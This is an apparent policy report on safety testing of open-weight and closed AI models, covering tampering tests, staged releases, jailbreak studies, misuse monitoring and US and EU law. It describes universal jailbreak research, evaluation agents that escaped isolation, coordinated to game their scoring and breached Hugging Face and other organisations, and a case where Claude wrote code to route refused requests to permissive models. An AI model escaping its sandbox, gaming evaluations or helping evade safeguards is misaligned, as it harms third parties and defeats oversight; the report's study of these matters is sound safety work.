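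METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions but removed one passage, which compared a draft of the study with the published version on thresholds. Thresholds were the one urgent matter that METR considered unresolved. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its test after outside criticism, but it cannot confirm that the model was below the High threshold, because METR never saw where that threshold was.

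### The public contest

After publishing the weights, OpenAI held a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unreported vulnerabilities in the two models. The contest widened the search well beyond biology and hacking to problems such as models deceiving users, exploiting loopholes in their instructions, hiding their abilities during tests or misusing tools to leak data.

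Jen Weedon, a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, welcomed the contest but doubted it would lead to much accountability. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) points out that OpenAI asked for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about or had dealt with. The rules also gave little attention to harms that trust and safety teams see often, including sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Weedon wanted OpenAI to report which findings it acted on, which it left alone and why. Without that, she argues, outsiders cannot tell whether a contest improves safety or only appears to.

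A prize for novelty is a sensible way to find unknown problems, since developers can already test for known ones. But entrants submit only their successes, so the results don't measure how often a model fails. The contest began after the release, so OpenAI could use the findings only to improve later versions. It could have held the contest earlier on a hosted version, when it could still have delayed releasing the weights if someone found a serious fault.

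Weedon also criticises the malicious fine-tuning study for focusing on determined attackers and hypothetical catastrophes. OpenAI did test gpt-oss for other kinds of harm and published the results in the model card, the document that describes a released model. Her concern still applies, particularly to open weights, because everyday faults in released weights are permanent too.

### How many developers run such tests

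Few developers have published anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, May 2026) proposes approaches to evaluating the risks that open weights add and that practices designed for closed models miss. It also reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

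The finding fits other evidence, but it is a harsh way to grade developers. The survey appeared after all of these models, so their developers could not have planned their reports around it. Counting families also gives a small model that would be of little use to an attacker the same weight as one near the frontier. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, was also the lead author of the earlier review that called tampering evaluations necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models, so the survey's standard comes from researchers with a settled view of what developers should do. Still, OpenAI had shown in August 2025 that a company could run a tampering test before release and publish the outcome, so developers that released models after that had an example to follow.

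A developer that publishes no report may still have run tests and kept the results private for fear of helping attackers, revealing its methods to competitors or creating evidence for a lawsuit. OpenAI published its scores but not its thresholds. However, the risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold the details of an attack, but seldom the fact that a test took place. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and did not release the altered weights, but still reported what the altered model could do.

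If a developer publishes no tampering results, the chance that it ran a test anyway depends on how often developers that test also publish. Suppose that half of 100 developers run tampering tests and 60% of those publish the results. Then 30 developers publish, 20 test without publishing and 50 do not test, so a developer that publishes nothing has about a 29% chance (20 in 70) of having run a test. If only 10% of those that test publish, 45 test without publishing, and the chance rises to about 47%. Nobody has measured the real rates. Developers with reassuring results have a commercial reason to publish them, so silence should make an outsider somewhat more worried about the results as well as about whether a test took place.

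A model's behaviour after release sometimes gives a better indication of what its developer tested. An old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so either DeepSeek had not tried it before the release, or it had tried it and released the model anyway. A company choosing a model would want to know which, but in both cases the model lacked a safeguard against that jailbreak.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. For a closed model, the difference indicates how much the public depends on the developer's safeguards. For an open-weight model, anyone with modest skill can remove the safeguards, so a report that includes only the results with safeguards omits those that matter most for misuse.

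### GLM-5.3 and staged release

Z.ai faced a harder decision with GLM-5.3 because it could not argue that the model was bad at hacking. Even its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had come close to the leading closed models in CAISI's tests. Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 but did much more post-training, with more tasks, more varied practice environments and more computing power. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company said the model's cyber skills grew faster than it expected. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

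These are the company's own figures. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so an attacker with Z.ai's resources could in principle have given them similar training and obtained a similar model, far more capable than GLM-5.2 as released. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI had found that extra cyber training added almost nothing. The two results are compatible, because the models differ in age and design and Z.ai probably spent much more. But together they suggest that a tampering test with 264 training exercises can miss gains that a larger effort would find.

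Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access through its own service. The service opened on 14 August 2026, and Z.ai said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after further safety evaluation and hardening. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that Z.ai kept to that schedule.

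The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risks remain acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. The developer of GLM-5.3 first handled the model as the framework recommends for the yellow zone, but two weeks later anyone could download it. This is consistent with the framework only if the evaluation showed that the model's risks were acceptable without safeguards, or if the period of restricted access reduced those risks.

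Restricted access can reduce risk. Partners may find a fault that the developer can fix in the weights, and the developer can change its plans after seeing how early users behave. Defenders also get time to use the model before attackers can run it without supervision. GLM-5.3 offers some evidence on this last benefit. Z.ai and security teams in China used its cybersecurity systems to look for flaws in open-source software and, after expert review, counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. When the model launched, 53 of them (about 2%) were public. Most of the rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the software's maintainers. The maintainers received warnings they would not otherwise have had, but two weeks is a short time to repair more than two thousand flaws.

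Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes into attacks. When the makers of an open-source browser fix a flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker who studies the correction can work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report of 29 October 2026 in which the model used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

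Z.ai's head start for defenders could do little about this, because every new fix gives attackers a new opportunity. Hardening could not have reliably stopped people who hold the weights either. The better remedy is for browser makers to deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them. A staged release could help if the developer or its partners found the danger during testing and warned the affected companies. Two weeks might be enough for a warning, but probably not for every software project to change how it delivers updates.

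In a separate analysis from October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities and matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to those closed models had therefore already had half a year to prepare, and Z.ai's two weeks added less than a tenth to that. The lag also lowers the marginal risk, though by less for attackers whom the closed services had turned away.

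The timing raises doubts about how much the evaluation could have affected the decision. Z.ai announced an approximate date for the weights before it had finished testing, so a long delay would have been embarrassing, though still possible. OpenAI had waited longer with GPT-2, a far weaker model. It withheld the weights over concerns about spam and offensive output and published them nine months later, according to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026). Developers also delay weights for reasons unrelated to safety. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports RedMonk's finding that the wait between announcement and publication has grown longer overall and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards business. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. A delay is therefore weak evidence of testing unless the developer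 explains what it did in the meantime.

Z.ai kept some influence over GLM-5.3 after publication through the licence, which requires certain businesses that host the model and earn more than a set amount to undergo a security review by the company. Criminals will ignore this requirement, but it may still matter because most people will use the model through a host, and established hosts have reason to respect the licence. The model has about 744 billion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone need ten 80-gigabyte chips, more than most people can run themselves. The requirement does nothing about hosts below the revenue threshold or groups that can afford their own machines.

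Anyone who saved GLM-5.3's answers to harmful and harmless prompts in mid-August could partly check what the two weeks achieved by giving the same prompts to the published weights. More refusals from the downloaded model would suggest that the hardening had changed the weights, provided no filter on the service had affected the earlier answers. Z.ai could answer the question more directly by publishing what its partners found, which faults it repaired and what result would have made it keep the weights private.

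## Tests and monitoring of closed models in service

For two weeks in August 2026, people could use GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's own service. A closed model remains available only this way, so its developer can keep monitoring how people use it and fixing the problems testers find. How much safety this adds depends on how well the service's protections work, and outsiders can check only some of them.

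### What a request passes through

Several safeguards can protect a closed model. An input filter may block a request before it reaches the model, and the model may refuse because of its training. If the model starts to answer, a monitor can read its reasoning or look for warning signs in its internal activations, and an output filter can stop the finished answer. Account checks work over a longer period, by limiting where people can use the service and banning those who misuse it. A red team tests whether a harmful request can get past all these safeguards, and how the developer responds when it learns that one has.

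*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI report, compares layered safeguards to a plane that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model wrongly answers 10% of them. One harmful request in a hundred gets through if the failures are independent, but ten in a hundred get through if the same disguise fools both layers. Testing each layer separately can therefore make the service look much safer than it is.

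Testers of closed models mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most harmful requests in a given subject. Someone planning an attack needs many answers, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use.

### What outsiders get to see

Government testers have sometimes had much more access to closed models than ordinary users, who see only whether an answer comes back. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said it had provided UK AISI with versions of its models that had some safeguards removed, test accounts with particular protections switched off, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. The two technical teams also met regularly.

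Testers learn something different from each kind of access. A version without safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by getting past them. Switching off one layer shows whether the layer behind it would have caught the same attack. The policy guidance specifies what a filter is supposed to block, so testers can distinguish a failure from a deliberate choice. Staff can confirm that a test account is set up like the public service.

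OpenAI reported that UK AISI sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. CAISI, the American centre, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An outsider who combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the model could have controlled the systems the agent was using. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

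### Government tests before release

UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, so it is not publicly known whether the changes worked.

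Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests itself. This hardly weakens the finding, since a developer has no reason to choose requests that make its own safeguards look bad. If the safeguards had held, OpenAI's choice of requests would have been a reason to doubt the result.

Citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected more red teaming to uncover similar ones, which suggests that the fixes had not removed the underlying weakness.

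UK AISI has broken every frontier model it has tested, so the time it takes to find a jailbreak is more informative than whether one exists. Xander Davies, who leads some of this work at the institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He credits engineering effort for the gains and found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't expect its next model to be harder to break merely because it is more capable.

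Seven hours of expert work would put off a casual user but not an organised group, and one expert can pass a finished jailbreak to many people. How useful it is to them depends on how long it keeps working. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find is of little use if it fails the next day, but it could support a whole project if it lasts for three months. Red-team reports usually give the time taken to find an attack but seldom the time until the developer blocked it, although the ability to block attacks is the clearest advantage of a closed service over downloaded weights.

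A voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that it did not at first cover open-weight models. Review before release matters most for open-weight models.

### FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI tested models with the access any paying developer has. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them automatically. In July 2026, they ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer had put together against flagship models from four companies. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

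Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the combinations in three rounds. A combination had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then half of another 24, and finally three quarters of the full 72. Those that passed all three rounds counted as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
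|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's results are more worrying than those from the random combinations. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and about 2%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, and anyone could find some of the components in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

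The dollar figures are less reliable because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they work better as a ranking than as prices. A provider that watched its accounts closely could also notice the search and ban the attacker. About one in 16 random combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Grok, and the first round of screening used 40 requests per combination, so an attacker who copied the method could expect to send more than 600 plainly harmful requests before succeeding.

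The counts of jailbreaks are probably too low. People who checked 600 of the answers found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that really worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and fail the final round, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the cut-off. But FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were technically correct, so some successful jailbreaks may have produced instructions that would not work.

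Findings of no universal jailbreaks also need careful interpretation. FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.5 either, an earlier model that it tested in the same way, yet UK AISI had broken that model's cyber safeguards in six hours. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the model's replies, and probably tested GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had updated the safeguards. In a random sample of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, human reviewers at first counted five as successful jailbreaks. The automated graders had missed all five, though a five per cent success rate is far from universal. Timm and colleagues therefore describe their test as a minimum standard that a model can meet and still be insecure.

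Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told reporters that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His point is fair but does not explain why two competitors withstood the same 1,500 attacks. FAR.AI attributes the difference to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and says that known defences exist for every kind of weakness it found.

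Less is known about repairs. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the flaws, and offers it to governments and established researchers on request. Its published results predate any repairs made in response. FAR.AI did test two versions of Grok about two weeks apart. The expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in the other four domains, including chemistry and cybersecurity.

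A fix can also disappear in a later model. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people to support extreme causes or commit crimes. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI and Google responded with fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that when FAR.AI repeated the test, Gemini 3 Pro had lost the improvement. Google could have caught this by running the old test on the new model before release.

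FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the test's harmful requests. It used open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models' safeguards often led them to refuse the task.

### What monitoring has caught

Once a model is in service, its developer can look for misuse that no red team thought to try. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, having identified them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware.

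Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that used Claude to operate more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to what they thought were real people. A filter that judges one message at a time would therefore have little evidence of the misuse.

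The same report contains five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. The largest case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Similar research can help people develop vaccines, but the work was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

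The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and reached Claude through a service that does not retain conversations, which hid what they were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

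Anthropic's filter therefore worked on its own service but did not stop the research. Through the investigation, the company and the authorities still learned about a programme they might otherwise have missed, which was arguably more valuable than blocking the grant application.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so all the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were weaker and had fewer safeguards. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help. Even so, a red team that tests only a company's newest model will miss what its older models still allow.

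The other three cases got past the filters without a jailbreak. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Claude helped because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. One of them asked Claude to keep descriptions of certain agents vague in official progress reports. None of these cases would count as a failure in a test that only measures whether the filter blocks what it was built to block. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

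Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and some of the agents. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also benefits commercially if governments conclude that powerful models should be available only through a monitored service.

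The record also contains only the misuse that Anthropic noticed, so the 832 banned accounts could be most of the malicious accounts or a small fraction of them. A developer could estimate the fraction by having testers covertly open accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse. If monitoring found 30 of 50 such accounts, it would catch about 60% of people who behave like the testers, and perhaps a smaller share of those who hide better.

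### Why downloaded weights leave no such record

Anthropic could report these cases because every request passed through machines it controls. A person who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware sends the developer nothing, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Companies that host open-weight models can keep logs, but nobody combines them into one record.

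Monitoring a closed service occasionally reveals some of what happens on private machines. Anthropic found a military researcher in China using Claude to write software that selected air defences to suppress, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario. The researcher had connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could read the requests to Claude and ban the account, but it could not monitor or stop the other model.

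Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed. Such models are easy to obtain, but the count doesn't measure how many people use them or what for. Closed models dominate published misuse cases because their developers can see misuse, so these cases cannot show which kind of model people misuse more. If all misuse moved to downloaded weights, fewer cases would be published even though misuse had not fallen.

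Developers of open-weight models can still respond to outsiders who report a fault. The security company Mindgard spent a week breaking the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, obtained instructions for explosives and chemical weapons, and alerted Moonshot. CBS News reported that Mindgard had received no reply. Moonshot could have used the report to train its next model or protect its own service.

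### What outsiders cannot verify

Closed services change without notice, so testers often cannot tell exactly which version they tested. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers let users choose an exact version and keep old versions available for a reasonable period, but they knew of no provider that promised this. An undated red-team result is nearly useless to someone choosing a model. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report at least the approximate version and the date.

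A service may answer requests with a different model from the one it names. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. It makes a similar allegation about DeepSeek, involving customers who used certain coding tools. Anthropic competes with both companies. If the allegations are true, anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through those services at the time may have measured Claude's safeguards instead. Testers can avoid this problem by running the published weights themselves.

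A provider's rules can also discourage testing. Researchers who fear losing their accounts may ask fewer questions or avoid the most dangerous subjects, where independent results would be most useful. An agreement with the developer removes that risk, but it also lets the developer choose its testers and sometimes what they publish, as in METR's review of gpt-oss.

### When tests reach real systems

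In July 2026, agents running on closed models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

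The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's incident report. OpenAI had every technical means of watching those agents, so the ability to monitor a closed model does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem in time.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest incident was in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

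To find out the worst a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards and give it tools and difficult targets. Safety then depends almost entirely on how well the test environment is isolated, and a model good enough at hacking to need such a test may also be good enough to find a gap in that isolation. Testers need to check the isolation before they start, monitor it separately from the model's score, and be able to stop every agent at once.

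Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). This was a reasonable response to the breaches, but it also suspended one of the few ways for outsiders to examine its models' capabilities. If a developer keeps releasing or upgrading models during such a pause, the public has to rely more on the developer's own tests.

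The incident at Hugging Face also showed a drawback of strict safeguards. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, safeguards blocked the work as if it were an attempted exploit, so the company turned to open-weight models. Open-weight models can also escape from a badly isolated test. If that happened on a private machine, the model's developer would have no logs to trace the attack, and the victim might never learn where it came from.

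## What the law has asked of testing since 2023

Developers chose most of the tests described so far themselves, and decided how much to publish. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have tried to make some of this testing compulsory. Their rules differ on who must test, whether an outsider must check the work, and whether making the weights public changes the requirements. The rules have also changed so quickly that a model can still be in use when the rule its developer tested it under is no longer in force.

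### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under its definition, AI red teaming is organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods usually do it. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how they trained and protected them, and how the models performed in red-team tests.

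The tests were to follow guidance from a federal standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any results on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached the 10^26 threshold at the time.

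The order required companies to report test results but did not expressly require any particular test, so a company that tested little had little to report. Nobody outside the company had to check the results. The reporting duty was the same for open-weight and closed models. A model counted as potentially dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous capabilities. This suits open-weight models well, because users can often remove their safeguards.

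Biden also ordered a study of whether open weights needed rules of their own. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the release of weights for the time being. The department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order, which had lasted less than 15 months.

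### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act goes further than the American order did by expressly requiring adversarial testing. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This category is meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 operations.

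Capable models can fall below this threshold. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. R1's further training would have had to triple that total to reach the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, including its number of users, but until it does, the provider has no duty to red team the model.

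The Act lets providers decide whether their own staff or outsiders do the testing. Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators also test a model with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.

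Under the Code, testers should also get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and safeguards should withstand both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model. This is difficult for a closed model and may be impossible for open weights with current methods, as every model in TamperBench failed. An open-weight developer who takes the Code seriously would have to show, as OpenAI tried to with gpt-oss, that the model is not dangerous enough for the missing safeguards to matter. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, declined. It must still comply with the Act but has to show this in some other way.

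Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation, including test results, and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 lifts both duties if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which providers must test and document as they would closed models.

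Many open-weight models also fail to qualify because of their licences. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excluded licences that forbid commercial use or restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set such a threshold, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

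Someone who modifies a downloaded model can take on its developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model using more than one third of the computation used to train the original becomes the provider of the new version. If the original figure is unknown, the modifier uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, but a new model with systemic risk needs the full set of tests.

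The computation threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider sensibly exempts a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, but it also exempts almost everybody who removes safeguards. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens. Repeating it on a model with a trillion active parameters would take about 1.8 × 10^21 operations. If training the original model took 10^25, the attacker would have used about 0.05% of the threshold. Computation measures how much someone has invested in a new model, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous they have made it.

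The law therefore makes the original developer responsible for testing for tampering, which the developer can at least do before release. This is probably the right choice, because a criminal who removes a model's safeguards will not submit documentation to EU regulators. But an honest company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, using far too little computation to trigger the duty to test again.

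### Enforcement and delay in Europe

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

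The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is much weaker for open-weight models, because the provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Separate duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose employees or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers must test these systems before putting them on the market and protect them against attacks such as inputs designed to cause mistakes. High-risk open-source systems are not exempt. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, moved to 2 August 2028.

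Companies that build on models with systemic risk got more time to comply, but the deadline for those models' developers to red team them did not change. A company that spent 2025 preparing a high-risk system on the original schedule did the work well over a year before it had to.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed a demanding testing bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care against critical harms, to be able to shut the models down, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Critics feared that it would discourage open releases. Legislators had already limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which exempted published weights. They had also exempted a company that fine-tuned someone else's model from a developer's duties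 unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The summaries must state how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer can report that none did, because the law does not require an audit. The law also does not prescribe a test. A developer breaks the law by departing from its own plan or misreporting its risks, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

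SB 53 treats releasing a model's weights as a way of deploying it, so an open-weight developer needs the same plan and summaries as a closed one. The revenue threshold makes more difference than whether the weights are open, because a company that gives its models away can have millions of users but too little revenue to be subject to the main duties.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For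 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, a frontier safety bill that congressional sponsors now group with the laws in California and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the bill had passed by the time Congress saw its own draft in June.

A similar bill failed in Utah. HB 286 would have required developers above the same 10^26 threshold to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

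### Washington's campaign against state laws

The letter to Utah was part of the administration's longer campaign against state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. After failing to get the moratorium through Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

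The order requires no tests and does not repeal any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to repeal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a further attempt to override state law. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as invalid wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law either.

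Pressure can still lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC objected that it removed many safety and testing requirements. Developers in California, by contrast, must still comply with SB 53, regardless of the administration's view of it.

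The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements in its own dealings with developers. An executive order from around the start of June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary.

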